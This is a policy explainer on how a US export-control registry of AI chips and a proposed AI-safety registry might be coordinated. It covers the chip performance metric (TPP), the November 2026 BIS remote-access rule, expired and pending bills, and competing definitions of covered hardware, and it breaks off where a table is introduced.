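# Coordinating two government registries of AI chips: one for safety, one for export control

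## Why two authorities would track the same chips

A chip registry is an official record of who holds which AI chips, where the chips are, and who receives them when they change hands. Governments have two reasons to keep one. An export-control agency wants to stop the most powerful chips from reaching certain countries and companies. A safety regulator, which oversees the risks of powerful AI models, wants to know who has enough computing power to train or run such a model. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets binding export controls on chips. The country does not yet have a safety regulator with powers over computing hardware, though bills have proposed one.

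Suppose an American cloud company installs a rack of AI chips (a cabinet of linked servers) in Malaysia. BIS needs to know who shipped the rack, whether it is still there, and whether a company with a Chinese parent is renting time on it. A safety regulator would need to know whether anyone is using it, together with hundreds of other racks, to train a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, even if the customer is a lawful American firm. If the rack were installed in Virginia instead, BIS would lose most of its interest because nothing would have left the country, but the safety regulator would still need the same information.

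Nobody has yet run two such chip registries side by side, so evidence on how to coordinate them comes mostly from legal texts and from other fields where two agencies register the same things.

### Chips, clusters and cloud providers

An AI chip is a processor that performs very large numbers of multiplications and additions at once. These operations make up most of the arithmetic in training and running a model. The best-known kind of AI chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU). A single chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so developers link thousands into a cluster, a set of machines connected by a network fast enough for them to work on one job together.

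Many developers do not own the clusters they use. They rent computing power from a cloud provider that owns the hardware, and send in work over a network without receiving a chip. Export lawyers call this remote access, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as using chips in another company's data center, typically by renting capacity there. A chip's owner and its user can thus be different companies in different countries. Each authority needs to know both, so a register of owners alone would not be enough for either.

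### Why governments can count computing power

Chips are easier to track across borders than software or research ideas, which are easy to copy, because chips are physical objects and few companies make the advanced ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI chip supply chain with that for nuclear equipment. Each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Belfield and co-authors estimate that about one in 400,000 chips produced is a most-advanced AI chip.

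The number of operations a cluster can perform is also simple to calculate. It is the cluster's speed multiplied by the time it runs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gave an example in a 2024 submission to BIS, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. A cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second reaches 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or between 11 and 12 days. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report training that used more than 10^26 operations to the government. A record of capacity therefore shows the most that the chips' holder could have trained in a given period, but a different kind of record is needed to show what the holder did train.

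*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues for tracking chips rather than searching for hidden data centers. A covert site may be hard to find, and many sites can now share one training job, but the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor from the factory onward. The paper also describes "compute accounting", in which a data center logs what its chips have done, lets an inspector verify the log, and then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

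Splitting one job across many sites also weakens Scher and Thiergart's scheme. Several facilities of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a run that none could manage alone, and a registry that lists only the largest sites might never show it. Scher and Thiergart are concerned with treaties that governments might cheat on. A domestic regulator dealing with commercial firms faces less determined evasion, though they note that many of the same mechanisms would work for domestic rules. Resale is a more ordinary problem. The Future of Life Institute warned that a chip can change hands several times until export controls no longer trace it, and that large developers replace their chips quickly and will probably sell the old ones.

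### How each purpose shapes the record

Export control began as control over where goods go. A seller needs a licence to send certain goods to certain places, and the agency wants to know where they went. For advanced chips, a company's ownership matters as well as its location. WilmerHale explains that the restrictions cover companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country in Country Group D:5, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies as the countries under a US arms embargo. BIS therefore needs to know who owns a company in Singapore as well as its address.

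Who uses a chip also matters for export control, because companies can rent chips instead of buying them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips appeared free to rent time on them in neighbouring countries, where new data centers went up to serve these companies. BIS had once advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the user. Its interim final rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" (the "November 2026 rule"), in effect from 19 November 2026, reverses that position for large amounts of computing power.

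The companies most able to train a dangerous model are mostly lawful domestic firms, so a safety regulator cannot use a list of barred countries to distinguish among them. Belfield describes the goal as a government knowing of every frontier training run on its territory and having assurance that none is unsafe, insecure or secret. This requires knowing how much computing power each holder has in one place, which developer is using it, and for what.

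The difference shows in the information that actual and proposed forms require. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters who send chips without a licence to American-owned companies in five countries must file monthly reports. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what those reports must contain. No safety regulator has issued a form yet, so the nearest equivalent is the information the Future of Life Institute asked the government to collect.

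| | Monthly export report (National Law Review) | Proposed safety record (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Parties to the transaction, their ultimate parents, any additional end users | Data-center operator, AI developer, identity of large cloud customers |
| Where | Ultimate destination | Current location of the chips |
| What | Control-list code, product name and stock number, processing performance, quantity | Chip models, total numbers, combined computing power |
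| When | Date of the transaction | Regular updates, with prompt notice of large purchases |
| Use | No field | Hardware behind each covered training run, customer's intended use |

An export report records that particular chips went to a particular company on a particular day. The safety record is an ongoing account of which chips are in a building and what has run on them. The safety authority could not work out what a data center holds by adding up export reports, because chips also break, move and change owners domestically. BIS, in turn, could not tell from a yearly count of a data center's chips which reseller they came through.

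The two authorities' purposes overlap. One stated aim of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is to stop companies from countries of concern from training advanced models on US chips. Training is also what a safety regulator would watch. BIS exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts for users, so it too now has to determine what a chip is being used for.

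### Measuring a chip

Any registry must define its covered hardware, meaning the chips and computers a given rule applies to, and the unit it counts. BIS defines covered hardware using Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs), the codes for items on the US export-control list. Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090.

The unit is total processing performance (TPP). The text of ECCN 3A090 in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

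**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate computations per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the number of bits in the longest number being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their values are added together.

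Multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable, since a chip can usually do twice as many operations a second on numbers half as long. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. A data-center chip at or above that figure falls under 3A090 without any further test.

NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, shows how the calculation goes and where it can go wrong. NVIDIA lists the most powerful version, the H100 SXM, at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, with an asterisk. The NVIDIA data sheet explains the asterisk: the figure assumes sparsity, and the speed without it is half as high. Sparsity is a technique that exploits regular patterns of zeros in a model to double the chip's nominal speed. BIS counts only dense arithmetic, without that shortcut. The steps are then:

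- Halve the advertised speed: 3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion dense operations a second.
- Multiply by the bit length: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP.
- Check the other formats, because the highest result counts. At 16 bits the dense speed is about 990 trillion operations, which again gives roughly 15,800. At 64 bits it is 67 trillion, which gives only 4,288.

The H100 therefore has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. This calculation does not need another factor of 2, because the data sheet's figures already count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. A clerk who overlooks the asterisk about sparsity would record 31,664, and two registries that treat sparsity differently would list TPPs for the same chip that differ by a factor of two.

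The measure for several chips together is aggregate TPP, the sum of their individual values. A server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of about 126,700.

TPP measures speed, while the safety proposals usually depend on the total number of operations in a training run. An official can use the first to estimate the second. Dividing the H100's TPP by 16 gives its speed in 16-bit arithmetic, about 990 trillion operations a second. At that rate, one chip would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 10,000 chips would need about 117 days. Both figures assume that the chips run at their theoretical peak throughout, so a real training run would take longer. A safety regulator could still make direct use of the TPP figures BIS already collects, provided someone also knows which chips work together and for how long.

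### Proposals for a registry

In 2024, *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, proposed a general register of high-end AI chips. Makers would register each chip, holders would report each transfer, and BIS would be in charge. The group expected the policy to improve export enforcement and prepare for later safety rules, such as limits on the computing power available to particular organisations.

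Convergence Analysis thought registration would be easy and transfer reports much harder. NVIDIA and AMD held more than 95 percent of the market for high-end AI chips, so BIS would have had to deal with only two or three American vendors. But the United States had no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between them. It would have had to stretch the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which it claims jurisdiction over some foreign-made goods that depend on US technology, and Convergence Analysis expected allies to object. The group also judged BIS severely underfunded for the task. It predicted that smuggling would fall immediately, but there was no working chip registry to test that prediction.

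In October 2024 the Future of Life Institute asked BIS to register every large aggregation of advanced chips inside the United States, down to the individual GPU. BIS was then proposing quarterly reports from developers of powerful models, and the institute wanted a hardware register to check those reports against. It defined a large aggregation as a cluster in one data center capable of 10^20 operations a second, but suggested that 10^19 might be a better threshold because such a cluster could complete a 10^26-operation run in about a quarter of a year. Chip sellers would at first rely on customers to tell them where the chips were. Within a year, sellers would have to confirm the location by timing how long a chip takes to respond to a signal.

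Belfield would give every state-of-the-art chip a unique identifier, either digital or physically part of the chip, and track it from the factory to its destruction. He says reports from six companies would suffice: NVIDIA, the manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Convergence Analysis had counted chip vendors, and it noted that most other designers keep their chips and sell cloud access to them. A chip that a company designs for its own data center may never be sold, so a sales register would not include it. That matters little to BIS as long as the chip stays in the country, but a safety regulator could miss one of the world's largest clusters.

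Belfield's scheme also comes closest to having two systems. The chip registry is part of his plan for export control, while reports on data centers and training runs are part of his plan for domestic safety regulation. The same inspections would serve both plans by checking a data center's usage reports and confirming that nobody had diverted its chips. Convergence Analysis and the Future of Life Institute, by contrast, both assigned the whole task to BIS, which would have left no second agency to coordinate with. Bills that would set up a separate safety office would create a need for coordination.

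As of December 2026, the United States has no general chip registry, and no authority besides BIS tracks computing power. BIS learns about chips mainly when someone applies for a licence or reports an export. When NVIDIA sells a thousand H100s to a data center in Virginia, no federal registry records where the chips are.

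## Listing the duties that already exist or are proposed

Coordinating the two registries requires an inventory of the duties that would supply them with data. For each rule or bill, the inventory should give the legal status on the day of writing and state who must report what, to whom, and how often. As of December 2026, the export-control entries come mostly from the November 2026 rule. The safety entries come from bills and from two regulations that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 but had not finished when the administration changed.

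The inventory should also note when each duty gives the government data. A monthly reporting duty does so every month, and a licence requirement does so only when someone applies. Under a record-keeping duty, the company keeps the data until an official requests it.

Under Executive Order 14434, the Bureau of Industry and Security now writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", so a search for relevant rules needs both the old and new terms. The surest way to find the November 2026 rule is to search for its regulation number, RIN 0694-AK50.

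### The export-control rule in force

The November 2026 rule is an interim final rule, so it binds companies from publication and BIS takes public comments afterwards. Comments close on 19 January 2027. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the comment period does not delay compliance. BIS could amend any of the duties below after reading the comments, so each entry needs a date.

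Most of the duties concern companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. This section calls them restricted companies. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in Group D:5, including China, Russia and Iran. All the filings in this table go to BIS.

| Duty | Who must act | What BIS receives | When |
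|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for data-center use (§ 744.24) | Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers covered hardware, including a data center's operator | Licence application | Before the shipment or the change of use |
| Licence for existing services (§ 744.24) | Foreign data centers that already served restricted companies above the limit | Licence application | Within 90 days, by 17 February 2027 |
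| Customer checks (§ 744.24) | Suppliers of covered hardware | Nothing routinely; the supplier keeps records and must be able to produce them | Before the shipment |
| Recommender-system report (§ 744.24) | Suppliers that rely on this exclusion | Customer, aggregate TPP provided, checks performed | When relying on the exclusion |
| Licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (§ 742.6) | Suppliers of covered hardware | Licence application | Before the shipment |
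| Monthly report (§ 743.10) | Suppliers that ship to American-owned recipients in those five countries without a licence | Details of each transaction | First business day of the following month |

The licence for data-center use depends on how much computing power restricted companies receive, not on the data center's total size. The limit is 12 million aggregate TPP, or about 760 H100s. An operator cannot stay under it by splitting the work between sites, because BIS counts "linked data centers" that share resources and workloads as one.

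*Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) explains that the requirement also covers a data center whose customer is not itself restricted but trains models for a restricted company, takes part in that training, or supplies models to such a company. An operator therefore has to know about its customers' customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer doubt that existing contracts always entitle operators to that information, so the first records under this rule may be incomplete.

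BIS requires a supplier, before shipping, to obtain information about how the foreign data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. If the data center cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. This gives a data center a strong reason to keep good customer records, but those records go to the supplier, so a safety regulator would not find a list of cloud customers at BIS.

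The duties also continue after delivery. According to National Law Review (2026), a supplier that ships without a licence must tell the recipient that a later change to the restricted use will need BIS authorization. BIS treats such a change as a transfer even if the chips don't move. WilmerHale notes that this applies to operators who had no part in importing the hardware, and that the data-center control has no exception for sites run by American companies.

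An example shows how these duties fit together. Suppose a supplier ships 1,000 H100s on 24 November 2026 to a Malaysian data center that belongs to an American cloud company:

- Because the recipient is American-owned, the supplier does not need the licence for Malaysia. It must file the monthly report by 1 December.
- The supplier must also obtain information about the data center's customer checks before it ships.
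- In March the data center rents 800 of the chips to a company with a Chinese parent. Those chips have an aggregate TPP of about 12.7 million, so the operator needs a licence before the rental begins.
- If it rents out only 700, the total is about 11.1 million and the operator needs no licence, provided that no linked site serves restricted companies too.

In the last case, BIS would have a record of the November shipment but not of the rental. The rule doesn't create a general record of who uses which chips.

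### Where the rule's duties are unclear

Even when a rule has been published, an inventory of duties can contain doubtful entries, such as who files the monthly report. Katten's list of key points assigns it to the American-owned recipients, but the body of the same article assigns it to the exporter, as do WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster. Someone who relied on the list would ask the wrong companies for data.

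The recommender exclusion has a more serious problem, because BIS describes it inconsistently. BIS's summary of the rule exempts these systems from the licence requirement without a time limit, and the rule's text makes the exemption depend on a report. But Katten found a passage in the preamble, the explanatory part of the rule, that lets operators serving recommender systems continue for only 90 days before they need a licence. If that passage prevails, the report may be of little use, since the same companies would have to apply for licences anyway. The exclusion is also narrow. A system that generates any text, images, software or other new content does not qualify, so a shopping site that shows machine-written descriptions with its recommendations would have to check carefully whether it qualifies.

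The deadline for existing services raises a similar difficulty because, as WilmerHale point out, BIS does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift. BIS also asserts that an older provision, § 744.23, has always required a licence for some of the same arrangements, such as a restricted company's remote use of more than half of a data center's computing power. That provision has no 12-million limit. BIS urges companies to disclose violations of it voluntarily, but Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. The inventory should list § 744.23 as in force, with its scope in dispute.

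Holland & Knight report a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only pre-approved parties, although BIS's summary names only the other five countries. The rule also now requires factories that make and package advanced chips to get a licence to transfer certain chips, wherever the chips are going, if the chip's designer lacks approved or authorized status with BIS. Those licences concern the designer's identity, which a registry could record as the first entry in a chip's history.

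BIS can also create duties by letter, using the rule's "is informed" provision to notify a single company that it needs a licence for particular items or destinations. These letters may not appear in the published regulations, so only BIS can supply a complete list of each company's duties.

The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted countries into tiers and created an authorization for approved data centers. BIS had never enforced it. The repeal also removes ECCN 4E091, which would have extended BIS's controls beyond hardware to model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished model.

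### Who is behind the rule, and how firm it is

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. A safety regulator that wanted BIS to add a field to a form or change a definition might therefore have to persuade the Treasury and the White House too.

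The rule's legal basis is not fully settled. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports of goods, software and technology, but renting out computing power is a service and involves no shipment. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to this kind of access, apparently because it thought it needed them. Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. The bill had not become law when WilmerHale wrote in November, and the firm questions whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule without it.

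BIS has a reply for at least part of the rule. It requires the licence for exporting, re-exporting or transferring hardware, which it already regulates, and calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". That argument is strongest when a supplier ships new chips to a data center that serves a restricted company. It is weaker when the chips have been in a building for two years and only the customer changes, because BIS then has to treat a new rental contract as a transfer of the chips. A court could uphold the rule for new shipments but strike it down for changes of customer. Collecting data on new shipments therefore has a stronger legal basis than collecting data on later changes of use, and a safety regulator should not rely on the rule as its only source of data on those changes.

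### The Chip Security Act

The export-control bill closest to a chip registry is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. As introduced, it would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location before sending them abroad, and to tell BIS promptly if they received credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its declared location, had gone to another user or had been the target of tampering. BIS could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user, and could require licence holders to supply the information.

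That record would contain much more than the monthly reports, though it would still omit chips that stay in the United States. BIS could keep the record but would not have to, so an inventory should not list it as certain to exist.

The Chip Security Act could become law as part of the annual defense bill, as the Export Control Reform Act did in the defense bill for fiscal year 2019. But a measure can appear in the House or Senate version of that bill and be dropped from the final text. The Chip Security Act therefore belongs among the proposals unless the final text of a defense bill contains it, and the entry should cite the version checked.

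### The two proposals of 2024

BIS once planned to collect safety information itself. In September 2024 it proposed a rule called *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*, to carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. American companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter of two activities, whether under way or planned for the next six months:

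- training a model with more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring or developing a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, with network connections faster than 300 gigabits a second.

BIS would then have sent each company questions to answer within 30 days. The questions would have covered how the company protected its training work from theft, who held the model's weights, and what red-teaming had found. Red-teaming means trying to make a model do something harmful in order to find its weaknesses.

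The plan's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries that matter to national defense. Export law alone would not have covered clusters that stay in the country. Under both laws, BIS could have kept both the export registry and the safety registry.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never issued a final rule. The reporting never started, so the plan's failure is weak evidence about whether companies could have met its demands.

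The Commerce Department's other proposal, a draft rule published in January 2024, would have made American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would have had to certify their procedures to the department every year and notify it within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer was training a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The rule's main purpose was to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously, and the AI reports were an addition.

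The department had not issued a final rule when the administration changed. The proposed AI reports were based on President Biden's 2023 order, which was revoked in January 2025. The proposed identity checks were based on a separate order that President Trump had signed in January 2021, which the revocation did not affect. A future cloud reporting duty, which would require firms that rent out computing power to identify customers or report their use, could be based on the 2021 order for foreign customers or on a new statute for all customers.

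### S. 5616

The most detailed plan for a safety regulator with duties covering hardware is S. 5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. Senator Mitt Romney introduced it on 19 December 2024 with four colleagues from both sides of the Senate. It expired with that Congress two weeks later without becoming law, but it shows what legislators thought such a regulator would need.

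The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, under a new Under Secretary for AI Safety, and authorized $50 million for it. BIS already has an Under Secretary, so two officials of equal rank would have served under the same Secretary. The office would have covered only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks from the most powerful models, and could not have required companies to evaluate their models for anything else.

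Section 5 contains most of the office's powers. Within a year of enactment, the Under Secretary would have had to design an evaluation for powerful models and write rules for three groups: model developers, data-center owners, and the companies that sell chips or cloud services. A developer would have had to run the evaluation before releasing a model and send in the results. The office could then open a review of up to 90 days and prohibit the release if the model's risks remained too high. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison. Other violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

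The hardware duties were far weaker. Section 8 would have required the owner of a large data center to report only the facility's location and the owner's name. For example, a data center in Virginia with 120,000 H100s would have a theoretical speed of about 1.2 × 10^20 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, which exceeds the bill's cluster threshold of 10^20 (the computing capacity above which a duty applies to the holder). From the report, the office would have learned that the site could exceed the threshold, but not by how much, nor how many chips were there, who operated them or which developer was renting them.

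The bill also did not specify how often owners must report. It only allowed the Secretary to set timelines by regulation. If the Secretary had required owners to report only once, the list would have gone out of date as they expanded or sold their sites.

Section 5 called for chip sellers and cloud providers to follow "know-your-customer" standards, which are rules on verifying who a customer is. Companies would have had to collect a foreign customer's name, internet address, place of use and beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately own or profit from the business. They would have kept this information themselves and sent the office a report on how they were following the standards. The standards also had to cover reporting customers or transactions that might threaten national security, so the office would have learned about suspicious customers but not ordinary ones.

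These checks applied only to foreign persons. The bill counted any company organised under American law, and anyone physically in the country, as a United States person. An American start-up could therefore have rented 50,000 chips without a check under these standards, even though the office might later have had to review its model.

Developers' reports had a similar omission. A model fell under the bill if its training used more than 10^26 operations, among other conditions, so a developer had to calculate the total to know whether the bill applied. But the bill didn't require the developer to report that total or name the cluster where the training took place. The Under Secretary could have requested additional materials during a review, but only after the developer had given notice that it wanted to release the model.

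The bill covered a model only if it was "accessible to users in the United States." It also defined a developer to include someone taking steps to start a training run, which suggests that its drafters wanted oversight to begin earlier. These definitions were hard to reconcile, because a company that trained a powerful model and used it only internally could have argued that the model had no users yet. The bill did not settle whether the company's own staff counted as users. So the office could have prohibited a release, but it would have had few means of finding an unannounced training run.

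The bill would have let the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute offer developers technical assistance and advice on reducing risks, but the institute would not have received the hardware reports. The institute, part of the Commerce Department, has since been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The next table sets S. 5616 beside the other proposals. None of them was in force in the form described.

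| Proposal | Status | Who would report | What | To whom | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS reporting rule (2024) | Never final | Developers of large models; holders of large clusters | Training plans, clusters, security, weights, test results | BIS | Quarterly |
| Cloud customer identification (2024) | Not final by January 2025 | US cloud providers | Identity-check procedures; certain training runs by foreign customers | Commerce Department | Yearly; training runs within 15 days |
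| S. 5616: data centers | Expired January 2025 | Owners of large data centers | Location and owner's name | AI safety office | Not set |
| S. 5616: chips and cloud | Expired January 2025 | Chip sellers and cloud providers | Compliance with customer-check standards; risky customers | AI safety office for compliance; recipient of other reports not set | Not set |
| S. 5616: models | Expired January 2025 | Developers | Compliance with testing and security standards; evaluation results | AI safety office | Evaluation before release; otherwise not set |
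| Chip Security Act (as introduced in 2025) | Bill | Exporters of advanced chips | Signs of diversion or tampering | BIS | Promptly on learning of them |

### The bills of late 2026

Legislators have returned to the idea of a safety regulator. The draft SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act would each put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published on 4 December 2026 by Transformer, a publication on AI policy. The AI Kill Switch Act would put the regulator in the Department of Homeland Security, so the regulator and BIS would answer to different Secretaries.

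A regulator in the Commerce Department would not necessarily collect data on computing power. S. 5616 would also have put its office there, and that office would have received little more than addresses. For each of the four bills, the inventory needs any operative clause that requires a developer to report the operations used in training, a data-center owner to report its capacity, or a cloud provider to name its large customers. A training threshold, the number of operations above which a law covers a developer, is not enough by itself, because it may determine who is covered without requiring anyone to report the figure. Until someone finds a reporting clause in a bill's current text, the bill's entry should show a proposed regulator and leave the columns for computing data empty.

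## Agreeing on which chips are covered

Most duties in the inventory apply only to covered hardware, which each text defines differently. S. 5616, the November 2026 rule and the Chip Security Act all use codes from the export-control list, but they use different codes. A product can therefore appear in one registry but not the other.

### The codes in each list

S. 5616, a U.S. Senate bill that has expired, would have covered chips under ECCN 3A090 or 3A001, and computers and other products under 4A090 or 4A003. According to National Law Review, the data-center control in the November 2026 rule covers 3A090 (except paragraph 3A090.c), 4A090, related ".z" items, and associated software and technology.

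The Chip Security Act's definition of covered chips has changed with each draft. As introduced, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) covered chips under 3A090 or 3A001.z. The newer wording in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Huizenga offered that June, covers 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z, related .z codes and "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items".

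The codes have these meanings:

- 3A090 has three main paragraphs. Paragraph a covers the most powerful AI chips, such as the H100, and paragraph b covers a band of less powerful ones. Paragraph c covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data.
- 4A090 covers boards with AI chips on them as well as whole computers.
- 3A001 is an older and much broader entry for electronic components. It includes fast analog-to-digital converters, which turn radar and other signals into numbers.
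- 4A003 is the older entry for powerful computers. A weather-forecasting supercomputer with no AI chips can fall under it.
- A .z paragraph covers products that belong under some other code but match the performance of 3A090 or 4A090 items. For example, 5A002 is an entry for encryption hardware, so an AI server with strong encryption may fall under 5A002.z.

The next table applies the three definitions to particular products.

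| Product | S. 5616 | November 2026 data-center control | Chip Security Act, June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| High-bandwidth memory sold separately (3A090.c) | Covered | Not covered | Covered, if for data centers |
| AI server under 5A002.z | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Fast analog-to-digital converter (3A001) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
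| Supercomputer without AI chips (4A003) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Gaming graphics card with a TPP above 4,800 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

S. 5616 would thus have applied to a seller of radar components but not to a seller of certain AI servers. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) lists seven .z codes for hardware, and S. 5616's four codes include only two of them, 3A001.z and 4A003.z. The first version of the Chip Security Act also named too few .z codes, and the June 2026 text fixes this by adding 5A002.z and "related" codes.

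S. 5616 covers memory because of a recent change to the export list. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) dates the new memory control to 2 December 2024, 17 days before senators introduced the bill. A bill with the same wording in November would not have covered memory. Memory also fits badly in a register that counts TPP. It stores data and does no arithmetic, so a memory maker would have nothing to enter in the TPP field.

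The June 2026 text does not cover the gaming card because it excludes products not designed or marketed for data centers. It also excludes ordinary central processors and chips that route network traffic.

The phrase "functionally equivalent" makes the Chip Security Act harder to evade, since a company could not avoid the law by getting a new code for an old product. But a registry has to either include or exclude each product, and two agencies could disagree about whether the phrase covers a particular chip.

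### Fixed, moving and independent definitions

A safety law can define the hardware it covers by copying the export list as it stands on one date (a fixed reference), referring to the list as BIS amends it over time (a moving reference), or setting its own technical test.

The choice matters because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changes the list often. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* rewrote the main test for AI chips in October 2023. BIS added memory to the list in December 2024, revised 3A090.a in a January 2025 rule, and published a correction to 3A090 a month later.

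Suppose Congress had passed a safety law in September 2023 with a fixed reference to 3A090. The entry then covered a chip only if it was fast and had fast links to other chips. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that in October BIS dropped the link-speed requirement and added a test for performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS wanted to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to get the same computing power. Under the fixed reference, a fast chip with slow links would have been added to the export list but stayed outside the safety law.

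A moving reference would have covered that chip on the day BIS did. In December 2024, it would also have subjected memory sellers to a safety law that Congress had written for processors.

A moving reference can also shrink a safety law's coverage. If BIS raised the 4,800 TPP threshold to 20,000 and dropped the density test to help American chip sales, the H100, at about 15,800, would leave the list. Its sellers would have no safety duties, although the chip would be as useful for training a dangerous model as before.

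Many trade decisions do not change the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials judge licence applications for certain chips going to China, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It amended the licensing parts of the regulations but not the list, which is in part 774, so a safety law with a moving reference to the list would have covered the same chips before and after.

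But some changes to the list depend on who designed a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) describes Note 1 to 3A090.a, under which a chip factory must presume that certain advanced logic chips belong in 3A090.a unless it can show otherwise, for instance because BIS has approved the designer. The November 2026 rule removed some ways to overcome that presumption for designers in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil. Two equally fast chips can therefore be classified differently because their designers are headquartered in different countries. This helps BIS catch front companies, but a safety regulator that used the same code would also be classifying chips partly by where their designers are based.

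An independent test avoids both problems. U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an export-control bill, shows what one could look like. It covers a data-center chip that meets any of these conditions:

- a TPP of at least 4,800;
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6;
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2;
- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes a second, links to other chips of at least 1,100, or at least 1,700 for the two together.

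A chip with a TPP of 2,300, a performance density of 2.8 and memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second narrowly fails the first three conditions but meets the fourth. TPP does not measure memory speed, which matters because a processor often has to wait for data. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, treats H100s and H200s as equal when it converts the November 2026 rule's limit into a number of chips, even though the H200's main improvement over the H100 is faster and larger memory.

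The AI OVERWATCH Act mixes all three methods. It sets its own test, covers anything under 3A090 or 4A090 with no date attached, and calculates TPP as BIS did on 1 January 2026. If BIS later started counting sparse arithmetic, an H100 would have a TPP of 31,664 on the export list but 15,832 under the bill.

The bill also shows how an independent test can become outdated. BIS could not change the technical conditions until two years after the Commerce Department sent Congress a national AI strategy. BIS would then have to consult two congressional committees at least 30 days in advance and win a majority vote of an interagency committee. A safety regulator with a similar procedure would probably update its test too slowly to keep up with new chips.

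The next table shows what each method would do after two changes, one real and one hypothetical.

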